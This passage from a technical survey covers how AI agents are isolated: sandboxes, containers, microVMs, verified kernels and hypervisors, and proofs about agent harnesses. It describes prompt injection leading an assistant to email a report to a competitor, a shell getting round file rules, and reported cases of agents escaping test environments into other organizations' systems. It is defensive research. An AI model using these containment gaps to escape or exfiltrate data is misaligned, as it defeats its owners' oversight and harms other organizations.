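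| Microkernel | Poor for Linux programs, unless Linux runs in a virtual machine | Good | Every use of a resource requires a capability | Strong | About ten thousand lines, plus the servers in use |

The entries for the harness are based on how refusals affect the model's context, the unchecked paths that Toyoda and colleagues list, the settings files that agents could rewrite in Li and colleagues' tests, and Anderson's rule about programs that run unchecked.

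The baseline for equivalence differs between rows. Process restrictions and containers use the real Linux kernel, so a permitted operation behaves normally and a refused one returns an error that programs are already written to handle. gVisor imitates that kernel, which explains the exceptions described by Google Cloud and by Perot and Chen. Virtual machines imitate hardware, and a microVM omits devices that few server programs need. A developer testing graphics software might therefore find a microVM inadequate even though it runs Linux well.

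Complete mediation is harder to summarize. Landlock has no rules for UDP, so Sandlock has to route that traffic through its supervisor. Everything that leaves a virtual machine has to cross a narrower boundary, but the hypervisor may forward a network packet without applying any policy to it. The entry for virtual machines therefore means only that a check at the boundary could be complete.

The last column makes the layers look more alike than they are, because the whole Linux kernel belongs to the trusted computing base of a process sandbox, a container, gVisor and Firecracker. The layers differ much more in their attack surface, the code that a guest can reach with input it chooses. For example, a program in a container may be able to call the host kernel's code for an obscure network protocol directly, but a program in a microVM can only call its own kernel's copy. Moving from a container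 to a microVM removes few lines from the trusted computing base but makes many of the remaining bugs much harder to exploit.

### What current agents use

Most large vendors chose the lightest kind of isolation for their command-line agents. Prasakis classifies the native sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build as relying on the operating system or a language runtime, without a separate kernel. According to *Tracekit Box*, Anthropic's sandbox-runtime confines the agent with operating-system restrictions and sends network traffic through a proxy that filters by domain. On macOS, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI can all use Seatbelt.

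This choice suits a tool that people install on a laptop, because the agent can use the compilers and project files already there, and the user needs neither administrator rights nor a disk image. Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs. He says it is not trivial to establish the same for Seatbelt, which shares the kernel but enforces a specific policy in it.

Separate sandbox products offer stronger boundaries. Of the 22 sandboxes in Prasakis's list, 12 give the guest its own kernel, seven share the host's kernel, one offers both and two use a language runtime. None uses a microkernel. His interest in microVMs probably influenced which sandboxes he included, so the proportions are not representative of the market.

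Many people use no sandbox at all. Fewer than 40% of the 68 agent users in Prasakis's informal survey ran their agents in one, though the sample was small and he recruited it largely through his own contacts and university. Sandboxes were often missing before agents too. *Sandboxing and Workload Isolation*, from the hosting company Fly.io, reports that in past consulting work the most common isolation mechanism was "nothing".

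Harnesses without strong isolation also tend to have simpler checks. In *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), all the projects that isolated agents in containers also had a policy engine, compared with 23% of the others. Harnesses that ran tools directly on the host more often relied on asking the user or filtering commands. Their developers may have been building small tools for trusted users, but if a harmful command gets past these simpler checks, there is little isolation to limit the damage.

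Cloud services more often use virtual machines. In an AWS guide to running Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, on AWS, each session runs in its own Firecracker microVM, which can last up to eight hours. The microVM receives a more limited key instead of the user's main Anthropic key. AWS Labs' *agent sandbox* uses gVisor and adds two network checks, one when the agent looks up a domain name and another in the kernel when traffic leaves.

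In November 2026, AWS introduced Nitro Sandboxes, which it says give each container the boundary of a hardware-isolated virtual machine. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM*, explains that a customer normally runs many containers on the one kernel of a rented virtual machine, called the parent instance. With Nitro Sandboxes, the parent supplies processor time, memory and input/output for further virtual machines, each with its own kernel. These run beside the parent rather than inside it, and the Nitro hypervisor separates them.

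There are two modes. Isolated mode protects the parent and neighbouring workloads from a compromised sandbox. Confidential mode also protects the sandbox from the parent's administrators and lets a workload prove what code it is running before it receives secrets.

InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) calls each sandbox a Firecracker microVM, whereas Vaughan-Nichols describes it as a direct guest of the Nitro hypervisor. The difference affects the trusted computing base, because if the Nitro hypervisor enforces the boundary by itself, a bug in the parent's Linux kernel should not let one sandbox take over another. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* reports that AWS has also begun to formally verify part of this hypervisor.

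The feature has no extra charge, but it limits capacity. According to InfoQ, it offers no direct access to GPUs, allows at most five sandboxes per virtual processor, and provides half the computing power on machines where each processor core runs two threads. The last restriction is plausibly a precaution against timing channels, because two threads on one core compete for the same hardware and can affect each other's speed.

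### Start time, memory and overhead

Sandboxes have to start quickly if an agent uses a new one for every command. Wang and Zheng list approximate start times of 6 milliseconds for Sandlock, 30 for the process sandboxes firejail and bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker without administrator rights. A slower start does not always mean stronger isolation. Docker has to prepare a file system and a network, which can take longer than starting a small kernel.

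An agent that runs 30 short commands a minute and starts a new sandbox for each would spend about 9 seconds of that minute waiting for Docker, 3 seconds for Firecracker or 0.2 seconds for Sandlock. If it keeps one sandbox for the whole session, it waits only once and the differences hardly matter, but every command then shares files and processes with the earlier ones. An agent can combine the two approaches by using one microVM for the session and a lighter process sandbox inside it for each command.

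The Firecracker project reports a boot time under 125 milliseconds, a memory overhead below 5 MiB per virtual machine and up to 150 new machines a second on one host. The guest's own kernel and programs need memory beyond that overhead. *Tracekit Box* reports boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds. AWS's guide for Claude agents gives under a second to several seconds for resuming from a snapshot, a saved copy of a running machine. A restored agent session has much more to load than a minimal test machine, which probably accounts for most of the difference.

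Once a sandbox is running, the overhead depends on what the agent does. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare, found that gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new TCP connection and 20% to 40% to sequential file reads. The healthcare system's agents spend most of their time waiting for a model, which takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would not notice the overhead. An agent that repeatedly compiles a large program would incur the file overhead thousands of times. Sandlock leaves ordinary file access to the kernel, and in Wang and Zheng's test the database Redis ran as fast inside Sandlock as outside it, within normal variation between runs.

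AWS reports near-native processor and memory performance for Nitro Sandboxes. This is consistent with the 1974 efficiency condition, since ordinary instructions run directly on the processor, but it does not indicate how long a program that uses virtual devices heavily would take.

### Two sandboxes at once

*Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*, by Eitan Geiger (Red Hat, July 2026), compares two kinds of protection, each alone and both together, with the same agent and model in all three setups. OpenShell restricts a process and sends its network traffic through a filter. OpenShift sandboxed containers, Red Hat's version of Kata, puts the workload in a virtual machine.

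The first test was an attempt to send the agent's environment settings, which can include passwords and keys, to an unapproved server. The second used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to change data that other containers on the host would read.

| Protection | Sending data to an unapproved server | Using a kernel flaw to affect other containers |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine only | Succeeded | Failed |
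| OpenShell only | Failed | Succeeded |
| Both | Failed | Failed |

The virtual machine failed to stop the first attack because programs inside it normally send data over the network, and it had no rule about destinations. OpenShell failed to stop the second because its restrictions hold only if the kernel works correctly.

Geiger ran the attack commands directly instead of waiting for a model to follow a planted instruction. This is a reasonable way to test a boundary because the result does not depend on the model's behavior. But the benchmark has only two attacks, each matching a known gap in one product, so it shows that the layers can complement each other but cannot be used to estimate how often the combination would fail.

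The order of the layers also matters. In the combined setup, OpenShell ran inside the virtual machine and shared the guest's kernel with the agent. Geiger notes that an attacker who exploits a shared kernel might be able to corrupt the enforcement program. A successful attack on the guest's kernel could therefore disable the network filter while the virtual machine still protected the host. The benchmark did not test this, because the kernel attack failed completely inside the virtual machine. Airlock and KAIROS avoid the problem by checking network traffic outside the agent's virtual machine.

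Two checks that depend on the same kernel can fail together, so combining layers does not simply add their strengths. A second sandbox contributes most when it relies on different code from the first or controls a different kind of operation.

### A permitted email and a forbidden one

No arrangement of the lower layers removes the need to decide what the user wanted. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email a sales report to Ana, a colleague. The assistant does so, but later it reads a web page with a planted instruction and emails the same report to a competitor.

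Both messages go through the company's mail server over an encrypted connection, so the kernel handles the same kinds of system call in the same order, with the same destination address. A hypervisor that forwards the traffic receives encrypted packets of about the same size for both. The recipient's name is inside the encrypted data, and the user's request exists only in the conversation.

Let o(a) be everything that a layer can observe about an action a, including what happened before it, and let d be the layer's rule for allowing or blocking. The rule can use only what the layer observes, so for any two actions a and b,

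o(a) = o(b) ⟹ d(o(a)) = d(o(b)).

If a is the permitted email and b the forbidden one, the layer has to allow both or block both. Neither a larger list of rules nor a formal proof that the layer applies its rules correctly would help.

The solution is to give the check more information. Sandlock can inspect web requests by method, host and path, which helps when a permitted and a forbidden service share one internet address. For encrypted traffic, the sandboxed program must trust a certificate that lets Sandlock's proxy read the data. A similar proxy for email could read the recipient's address and block messages to the competitor.

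But the recipient alone is not always enough. The user might ask the assistant tomorrow to write to the competitor, and the same message to the same address would then be legitimate. Distinguishing these cases requires a reliable record of the user's request, which the harness has and the kernel does not. AWS divides the work this way for its own agent tools, using microVMs to isolate the code that agents run and a separate policy service to authorize their tool calls. A fixed policy in that service can enforce a list of recipients, but it still needs the user's request as an input if permission depends on that request.

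The lower layer remains useful because it can make the higher check unavoidable. If the agent's virtual machine holds no email password and the network filter blocks the mail server, a script the agent writes cannot send a message directly. It has to use an email tool outside the machine, where a program can compare the recipient and the text with what the user asked for.

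## What has been formally proved about kernels, hypervisors and agent harnesses

Popek and Goldberg's condition does not rule out mistakes in a hypervisor's own code. Researchers have since proved that a few kernels and hypervisors contain no such mistakes. In 2026, two groups applied similar methods to agent harnesses.

### The parts of a machine-checked proof

A machine-checked proof about a program has four parts:

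1. a specification, which describes in formal logic what the program should do
2. a model of the code, which describes what the program does at each step
3. a proof that the specification allows everything the model can do
4. a list of assumptions about whatever the model leaves out

In the earlier example of a guest with 200 memory locations, the specification could require that when the guest asks for the register value (l, b), with l between 0 and 200, the real register ends up holding (l + 100, min(b, 200 − l)). For (20, 300), that gives (120, 180). If the code loads (l + 100, b) instead, the proof fails, because the loaded value differs from the required one whenever l + b is more than 200. A tester would find this bug only by trying such a pair, but a proof has to cover every pair. The proof would assume, among other things, that the processor compares addresses with the register as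 its manual describes.

Engineers build these proofs with a proof assistant, which AWS's *Isabelle/HOL* describes as a tool that helps people develop formal proofs. The computer checks each step of the proof, but it is harder to check that the specification matches what people want. The seL4 Foundation, which maintains the seL4 microkernel, warns that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

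### seL4

On July 29, 2009, researchers in Australia finished proving that seL4's C code implements its specification. Anderson's 1972 panel had asked for a protection mechanism small enough to verify, and seL4 was the first kernel with a machine-checked, code-level proof.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists functional correctness and three security properties. Functional correctness means that the kernel's C code behaves as specified and does nothing else, which rules out common errors such as writing past the end of a buffer. Under the security properties, a program running on the kernel cannot change data without authorization (integrity), learn another program's information without authorization (confidentiality), or interfere with another program's access to resources (availability). Researchers proved the security properties for the specification, and functional correctness extends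 them to the code.

Availability in seL4 depends on how the kernel gets memory for its own records. Most kernels keep a shared pool for these records, so a program that creates thousands of processes may exhaust the pool for everyone. Heiser (2026) explains in *seL4* that this kernel has no such pool. At startup it gives all free memory to the first program, and any program that creates a new process must supply the memory for the kernel's records from its own share. A program can therefore use up only its own allotment. This extends the 1974 requirement of resource control to the kernel's own memory.

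The compiled binary may still behave differently from the C code as modelled in the proof, because compilers have bugs and some C code can be interpreted in more than one way. A separate set of tools therefore proves that the binary behaves as the proof assumes the C code does. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, this covers 32-bit ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors. On those processors, the compiler is no longer part of the trusted computing base.

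The first proof of seL4's functional correctness took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. The seL4 Foundation's *Fact Sheet* now lists 1.3 million lines of proof. Heiser argues that the original effort was no greater than for other high-assurance software, which comes without a proof. But he also reports that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If that relationship held for a kernel with a specification ten times as large, the same kind of proof would take about 1,100 person-years.

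### Which versions of seL4 the proofs cover

Andronick points out in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a downloaded copy of seL4 is not automatically a verified kernel. The proofs apply to particular processors and settings. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with proofs announced later in 2026. "No" in the middle columns means that the Foundation lists no completed proof.

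| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary | Hardware support for guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 32-bit Arm as a hypervisor | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V with limits on processor time | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No | No |

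The 64-bit Arm row is the most useful for isolating agents. Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for that architecture in 2026. Barry (2026) explains that the security proofs now include the virtual processors that seL4 gives to guest operating systems. These were hard to include because a guest's values may remain in physical registers when the kernel switches to another guest.

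The x86 row is the least encouraging. Many laptops and servers use x86, but seL4 has no security proofs for it, and the functional correctness proof covers only the kernel without its virtualization support. Heiser notes that all the proofs apply only when seL4 runs on a single processor core. Work on proofs for several cores is in progress.

### What the proofs take for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* gives a list of conditions, including these:

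- The hardware works as the formal model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm are correct. They mostly handle entering and leaving the kernel.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- About 1,200 lines of startup code leave the kernel in a correct initial state.
- No device overwrites memory that it should leave alone.

The last condition matters because a network card can write incoming data straight into memory, bypassing the processor's checks. A bad driver could direct the card to overwrite the kernel. Many computers have hardware called an IOMMU that limits which memory a device can reach, but no verified configuration includes it in the proof. The confidentiality theorem described by NICTA (2013), the Australian research center where the work began, also required the kernel to deliver no device interrupts.

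The proofs also leave out timing. When one program reads memory, it changes the contents of the processor's cache, which can slow another program's reads of its own memory. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) uses this example to show why protecting memory is not enough. seL4's confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference that covers only what its model includes, and the model does not include these delays. In June 2026, researchers were still working on a proof that seL4 can prevent them.

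### A Linux guest on top

Suppose a company runs a coding agent in a Linux virtual machine on seL4, in a verified 64-bit Arm configuration, and keeps its signing keys in a second virtual machine. The proofs show that even if the agent takes over its own Linux kernel, it cannot read the keys in the second machine's memory, provided the proofs' assumptions hold and the setup gives the agent no route to that memory.

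The proofs don't cover what happens inside the agent's virtual machine. The Linux kernel there has no such proof, so its file permissions and process sandboxes are only as reliable as on any other Linux computer. The company also needs to pass data in and out, and the verified kernel's proof doesn't cover whether the programs on that path make good decisions.

Each virtual machine has its own monitor program, which imitates devices for the guest. Heiser says that a faulty monitor cannot break isolation between virtual machines, because seL4 confines it like any other program. Device drivers are more of a problem. LionsOS, a system built on seL4, can run an existing Linux driver in its own virtual machine, but it relies on an IOMMU to keep the device from reaching other memory, and the kernel's proof does not cover the IOMMU.

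Some of the remaining code is small enough to verify. For example, a LionsOS driver for one Ethernet controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in Linux's driver for the same hardware. Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS to be finished in 2027. A verified LionsOS would help with networking and storage, but the agent's compilers and shell would still run on unverified Linux.

### Verified hypervisors

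KVM, the hypervisor that Firecracker relies on, is part of a code base of more than two million lines that wasn't designed for formal proof. To avoid verifying all of it, researchers at Columbia University reorganized KVM so that a small core controls access to guests' memory and registers, and the rest of the code no longer has to be trusted with either. By verifying the core, they proved that the resulting hypervisor, SeKVM, protects the confidentiality and integrity of guests' data. SeKVM shows that engineers can prove isolation for an existing hypervisor if they first separate the code that enforces it.

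AWS designed its Nitro Isolation Engine for verification from the start. It is a small component, written in Rust, that separates virtual machines on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processors. The announcement *Nitro Isolation Engine* reports about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in Isabelle/HOL, and the total later grew to around 330,000. They establish three main properties:

- Functional correctness: every operation, such as creating a virtual machine or mapping its memory, does what the specification requires. It also finishes and causes no memory errors.
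- Confidentiality: an observer cannot distinguish two states of a guest that differ only in its private data, except through information that the specification allows out.
- Integrity: operations on one virtual machine do not affect the private state of another.

PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026) makes clear that the confidentiality theorem depends on how the observer is defined. If that definition leaves out something a real attacker can measure, the theorem doesn't cover it. AWS similarly says that its claim about memory errors holds if the modeling assumptions are accurate.

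AWS's proof covers a narrower job than seL4's but is already relevant to a commercial cloud. An agent's owner can't assume it covers every AWS sandbox, because the announcement concerns Graviton5 machines and AWS limits functional correctness to "every verified hypercall" (a hypercall is a guest's request to the hypervisor).

Android's hypervisor, pKVM, has been tested against a specification, which establishes less than a proof would. *Escaping the Quicksand*, by Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, lists pKVM among recent successes in formal specification and cites a project that used a specification of it as a test oracle. A test oracle is a specification that a computer can run to decide whether an observed behavior is allowed, so engineers can generate tests automatically without writing down the right answer to each one. For the guest with 200 locations, a test oracle would reject (120, 300)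 as soon as a test produced it, but it would not show that other requests are safe.

### Certification

Government buyers have long asked for evidence that software is secure, usually a certificate. The main international standard is the Common Criteria. Heiser explains that a buyer's requirements go into a protection profile, a standard set of security properties, and an accredited authority certifies that a product meets it. Evaluation levels run from EAL1, which requires little more than showing that someone has tested the product, to EAL7, the strictest.

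Certification and proof establish different things. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs & Certification* describes certification as an assessment against an existing standard, in which verification is usually one of several requirements. An evaluator can consider things that a theorem about code doesn't cover, such as how the developers work. But a product certified at a low level can still have many bugs, and even a high-level certificate applies only to the product and hardware that the authority evaluated.

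One profile's history shows how restrictive this can be. In 2008, the INTEGRITY-178B kernel reached EAL6+ against a profile for separation kernels, on fairly simple hardware. The US National Security Agency (NSA) then looked at moving the kernel to ordinary desktop computers. According to *Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2021), the agency concluded in March 2010 that validation was infeasible on such complex hardware. It withdrew its endorsement of the profile and stopped certifying products at EAL5 and above.

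The same complexity affects seL4, but its proofs assume that the hardware is correct. The Foundation says that seL4 exceeds EAL7's development requirements. That is a reasonable claim about the strength of the software evidence, but it isn't a certificate and doesn't resolve the NSA's uncertainty about hardware.

### A proof about an agent's action loop

A harness is ordinary software, so the same methods can apply to it. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) present what is, to their knowledge, the first deductive verification of an agentic framework, meaning a proof about its behavior rather than a set of tests. They verified PocketFlow, which its developer describes as having 100 lines. Developers use PocketFlow to arrange an agent's steps in a graph, and a loop moves from one step to the next according to the action each step returns.

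The proof assumes nothing about the model's training or goals. It represents the model as a procedure with no body in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The checker must therefore allow for any value of the procedure's return type, which lists four kinds of action.

Their policy for PocketFlow has three rules:

- The agent may read files only inside a chosen workspace directory.
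- It may call only tools on an approved list.
- It may continue only until it reaches a set number of steps.

A policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on a single step, where s is the harness's state before the step, a is the action the model requested, e is the resulting event at the boundary with the outside world, and s′ is the state afterwards. For example, if the model requests a file outside the workspace, the harness must produce an event that has no effect.

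The main theorem compares a simple abstract model of the harness with a more detailed one. The first premise is that the abstract model obeys the policy at every step, for every possible sequence of actions. The second is that every step of the detailed model matches an abstract step with the same action, and that the detailed step obeys the policy if the abstract step does. It follows that the detailed model obeys the policy at every step, no matter how the AI model chooses its actions.

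Moon and Varshney use induction to carry a safety rule from one model of the harness to another. The two models start in matching states, and each matched step leaves them in matching states, so they match throughout any run. Popek and Goldberg used the same kind of argument in 1974 to show that a guest behaves alike on two machines.

The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how capable the model is, because the theorem covers every sequence of the four kinds of action. Likewise, the 1974 theorem holds for any program the guest runs. A limit based on how often a model misbehaved in tests may not hold for a new model, which may behave differently.

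### What the PocketFlow theorem leaves outside

The theorem concerns events at the modeled boundary. To apply it to a running agent, Moon and Varshney assume complete mediation, meaning that every outside effect available to the agent goes through that boundary. A direct Python call that opens a file would bypass the boundary, as would a flaw in the Python runtime, the operating system or the hardware.

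The verified loop runs as Python code that Dafny's compiler generates. Unlike seL4's proofs on ARMv7, the loop's proof assumes that the compiler is correct. It also assumes the correctness of a small piece of code that turns the model's raw text into one of the permitted actions. The theorem does not cover timing or whether the agent's answers are true.

The most serious limit for coding agents comes from the second rule. If the approved list includes a shell, the model can use it to print a private key from outside the workspace. The loop allows the call because the shell is an approved tool, and the file rule does not apply because the loop does not read the file itself. Li and colleagues found this gap in Gemini CLI. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that, with a general shell, their guarantee is only as strong as the shell's own limits.

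They therefore recommend narrow interfaces with a sandbox underneath. They rate sandboxes as giving less assurance than their own method, because engineers check sandboxes by audit and testing. That is fair for Docker and Firecracker, two of their examples. But seL4 and the Nitro Isolation Engine are lower layers with proofs, and those proofs cover any program in the guest, including a shell.

### L3M

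*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that supports a much wider range of work. Its agents can edit files, use Git, fetch web pages, create further agents and write new tools for themselves. The harness is written in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant, so its developers could prove theorems about checks in the code that runs.

L3M controls access with tokens, which are values in the program that ordinary code cannot create. At startup, the harness creates a token for each kind of access in the agent's grant, such as access to a directory or a list of websites. Every operation on files, the network or Git needs the matching token, so a tool that tries to make a network request without a network token will not compile.

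The table gives the main theorems in words.

| Subject | What L3M's developers proved | What remains outside |
|---|---|---|
| File paths | A file tool cannot name a path that climbs out of the agent's directories | Links that lead elsewhere, which the harness checks as it runs |
| Delegation | A new agent's grant never exceeds its parent's, and no agent can issue a grant to itself | Later changes that a human makes |
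| Tokens | The harness creates a token only for access that the grant includes | Forgery, which checks during the build prevent without a proof |
| Budget | Lending part of a budget to new agents does not increase the total | Later loans and returns |
| New tools | A program that an agent writes can directly name only approved building blocks | The code that processes and carries out the program |
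| Review | Under default settings, the harness always reviews a tool if its effects cannot be undone and no token limits them | Whether the reviewer decides well |
| Undo | The harness can restore a file it saved before an edit | Git's storage, which the proof assumes is reliable |

The budget theorem is easy to state as an inequality. If a parent has a limit of p model calls, lends c₁, c₂ and so on to its children, and keeps r available, then

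c₁ + c₂ + … + r ≤ p.

If a parent has 100 calls and lends 30 and 50 to its children, it can keep at most 20. The theorem covers one batch of loans. Covering a whole session would need a further proof that accounts for children returning unused calls and the parent lending those calls again.

While formalizing the rule on delegation, Eisenach and colleagues proved that an agent's grant can exceed that of the agent at the top of its tree, though it is easy to assume otherwise. This can happen even with a direct child, because the child receives access to its parent's own Git branches, which the parent's stored grant does not list. To prove an upper bound on every agent's grant, they had to add such branches to the grant at the top.

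L3M's threat model assumes that an attacker already controls the model's choices through text the model has read. The checks do not depend on the model's cooperation, so they give a more capable model no more authority than a weak one. The model may still do harm with the authority it has. For instance, an agent that can read a key and push to a public repository can publish the key.

Eisenach and colleagues state that "there is no session-wide safety theorem". They proved properties of individual checks and argue informally that the checks work together. PocketFlow's theorem covers a whole run, but of a much simpler loop. L3M's proofs assume that the Linux kernel, Git, Lean's compiler and a few small C files are correct. seL4's proofs do cover a kernel, but they don't extend to an agent harness running on it.

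Agents complete fewer tasks under the restrictions. Eisenach and colleagues ran 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, three times each in every setup, always with Claude Opus 5. The figures are the share of tasks solved at least once.

| Harness | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell and no review | 41.7% |
| L3M with only tools that are undoable or limited by a token | 27.0% |

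Eisenach and colleagues emphasize that L3M in its most restricted setup solved about two thirds as many tasks as it did with a shell. It also solved fewer than half as many as Claude Code. Part of that gap comes from L3M being new and untuned, since it trailed Claude Code even with a shell. The drop from 41.7% with a shell to 27.0% in the most restricted setup is the better estimate of the restrictions' effect, although it is rough because there were only 37 tasks.

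### The model and the system

A common objection to formal verification is that it proves properties of a model, while attackers target the actual system. In a keynote abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan makes the related point that each part of a system may behave exactly as proved while the combination remains unpredictable.

Recent seL4 releases give this objection some support. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) fixed a fault that let a program with enough authority crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm systems, including verified ones. Another fault on Arm could let one guest's kernel overwrite another guest's register value. Both faults were in operations that the proofs assume to be correct, namely cache maintenance and switching between guests. In an unverified x86 configuration, a guest working with its monitor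 program could escape and run code with full kernel privileges.

The usual reply is that the proofs have held wherever they apply. The Foundation reports that testing and use since 2009 have revealed no functional correctness defect in verified code. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unproved code in the kernel, including the startup and hardware-handling code. CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, provides similar evidence. Testers ran it for about six years of processor time and found none of the kind of errors in its verified middle stages that they found in every other compiler they tested.

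This record is convincing evidence that the proofs work, but it also gives attackers reason to look at the assumptions. A machine can still crash if one of them is wrong. That isn't a reason to prefer an unproved kernel, which also depends on its hardware, startup code and assembly code being correct, as well as everything a proof would have covered. With a written list of assumptions, reviewers have a few thousand lines to examine instead of a whole kernel.

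Reviewers have begun to use the list this way. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, version 17.0.0 followed an audit of code that the proofs do not cover, and the Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting some of the problems.

The gap is wider for agent harnesses, partly because they rest on so much unproved software. Specifications for agents are also harder to write, and a wrong one can pass every check. Moon and Varshney found an example when they had language models write the specifications and proofs for two small agents. One agent recorded each document it read in a list called docs_read, but their template only had a list for tool calls. When the model writing the specification could see the agent's code, it left the tool-call list empty. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because no calls were recorded, and the documents went unchecked.

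Dafny accepted the proof, which also passed three extra tests that Moon and Varshney had designed to catch weak specifications. Two of these tests deliberately damage the proof to confirm that the checker then rejects it. When the writer could not see the code, it treated each document read as a tool call, and the rule applied to some cases. Moon and Varshney suggest adding a check that every safety rule applies to at least one reachable case.

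### What proof costs and what AI has changed

For decades, formal proof took so much work that it was limited to small and valuable programs. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, writing in July 2026, say that each of the successes they list took a substantial research group many years. They say the mathematics is only part of the difficulty. To prove something about a C program down to the hardware, engineers also need precise definitions of C, the compiler's internal language and the processor. Many companies would benefit from these definitions, but no single company has enough reason to pay for them.

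AI has already reduced the effort of writing some proofs. Moon and Varshney used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 to produce the specifications, models and proofs for their agents. Each of four runs used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny checked each path through an agent in 2.5 seconds or less. This is far less effort than seL4's 11 person-years, but they were also proving things about a much smaller system, and much of the seL4 work went into a far more detailed account of a real kernel.

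AI is well suited to this work because nobody has to trust the proof's author. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod note that a small conventional program can check a proof whether a person or a model wrote it. A model can therefore make thousands of failed attempts without weakening the final result. But no program can check that a specification expresses what its owner wanted, as the empty list of tool calls showed.

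They also expect AI to increase the need for proof. As code becomes easier to write, programs will probably grow larger and have more places for errors. Automated bug-finding helps attackers at least as much as defenders, and they doubt it will catch every flaw. They recommend writing precise specifications early, using them first as test oracles, and attempting proofs where the extra assurance is worth the effort. A harness developer could start by specifying a single rule, such as the one for file paths, and testing every tool that can open a file against it.

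Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod estimate that building the shared definitions and tools would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which they call an infinitesimal fraction of current spending on AI.

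## What isolation can assure against a determined agent

seL4's proofs hold no matter what the guest is trying to do. Most agents run on kernels and hypervisors without such proofs, so their owners need some other reason to expect the isolation to hold against a determined agent, one that searches for ways past its limits. The case rests on four premises:

1. The 1974 theorem covers every program a guest might run, so the guest's intent makes no difference.
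2. The theorem's guarantee carries over only to a correct hypervisor on hardware that matches the model.
3. Deployed hypervisors have flaws.
4. A more capable agent finds more of those flaws.

Assurance therefore depends on how large the trusted computing base is, how thoroughly someone has verified it, and what access the owner granted the agent.

### How well the premises hold up

The point about intent is the best supported because it is part of the theorem. An agent can affect a processor only by getting it to execute instructions, and any sequence of instructions, however skillfully chosen, is a program. But the theorem's guarantee is narrower than it may seem. Equivalence means that a harmful program works as well in the virtual machine as on a real one, and resource control does not restrict what the guest does with the resources it is allotted.

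A correct hypervisor matters more with a determined agent than with ordinary software. A mistake in a rarely used routine may do no harm for years if no guest calls it, but a determined agent looks for such routines.

Schneier (2026) reports in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that an ordinary virtual machine failed to contain a cyber-capable model in a test by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2026. One test can't show how other hypervisors would perform, but few engineers would dispute that large programs contain exploitable bugs if they haven't been formally verified.

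Also in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had left test environments and got into other organizations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU may open investigations. These incidents support the premise about capability only indirectly, because they don't show how weaker models compare with stronger ones. The premise is still very plausible, since finding flaws in software is a programming skill like any other.

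A simple calculation shows how the premises combine. Suppose the code within a guest's reach contains n exploitable flaws, and the agent finds each one with probability p during a session. If the flaws are independent, the probability that the boundary holds is (1 − p)ⁿ. With made-up values for a weak and a strong agent:

| Flaws within reach | Weak agent (p = 1%) | Strong agent (p = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
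| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 99% | 80% |
| 5 | 95% | 33% |
| 20 | 82% | 1% |

Only the first row is unaffected by the agent's skill, and only a proof can give good grounds for believing that a system belongs there. If nobody fixes the single flaw in the second row, even the weak agent has about a 63% chance of finding it at least once in 100 separate sessions. Real flaws aren't independent, because an agent that finds one bug in a piece of code will often find related ones, but more sessions still raise the chance of finding a flaw.

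Defenders can use capable models too, and every flaw they fix lowers n. This is a good reason for some optimism about small, stable hypervisors. It helps less with code that grows every month, because the agent needs only one flaw that defenders have not found and patched before it runs.

Isolation doesn't prevent an agent from doing harm with what it already has, such as a signing key on its virtual disk. Owners can reduce the damage, regardless of the hypervisor's quality, by giving the agent less inside the virtual machine and keeping little of value on the host.

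### Guillotine

Sharing less hardware and software with the guest leaves fewer flaws within its reach. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor built on this principle for AI models that might be malicious. The attacker in its threat model is a deployed model that may study its sandbox to learn how to escape.

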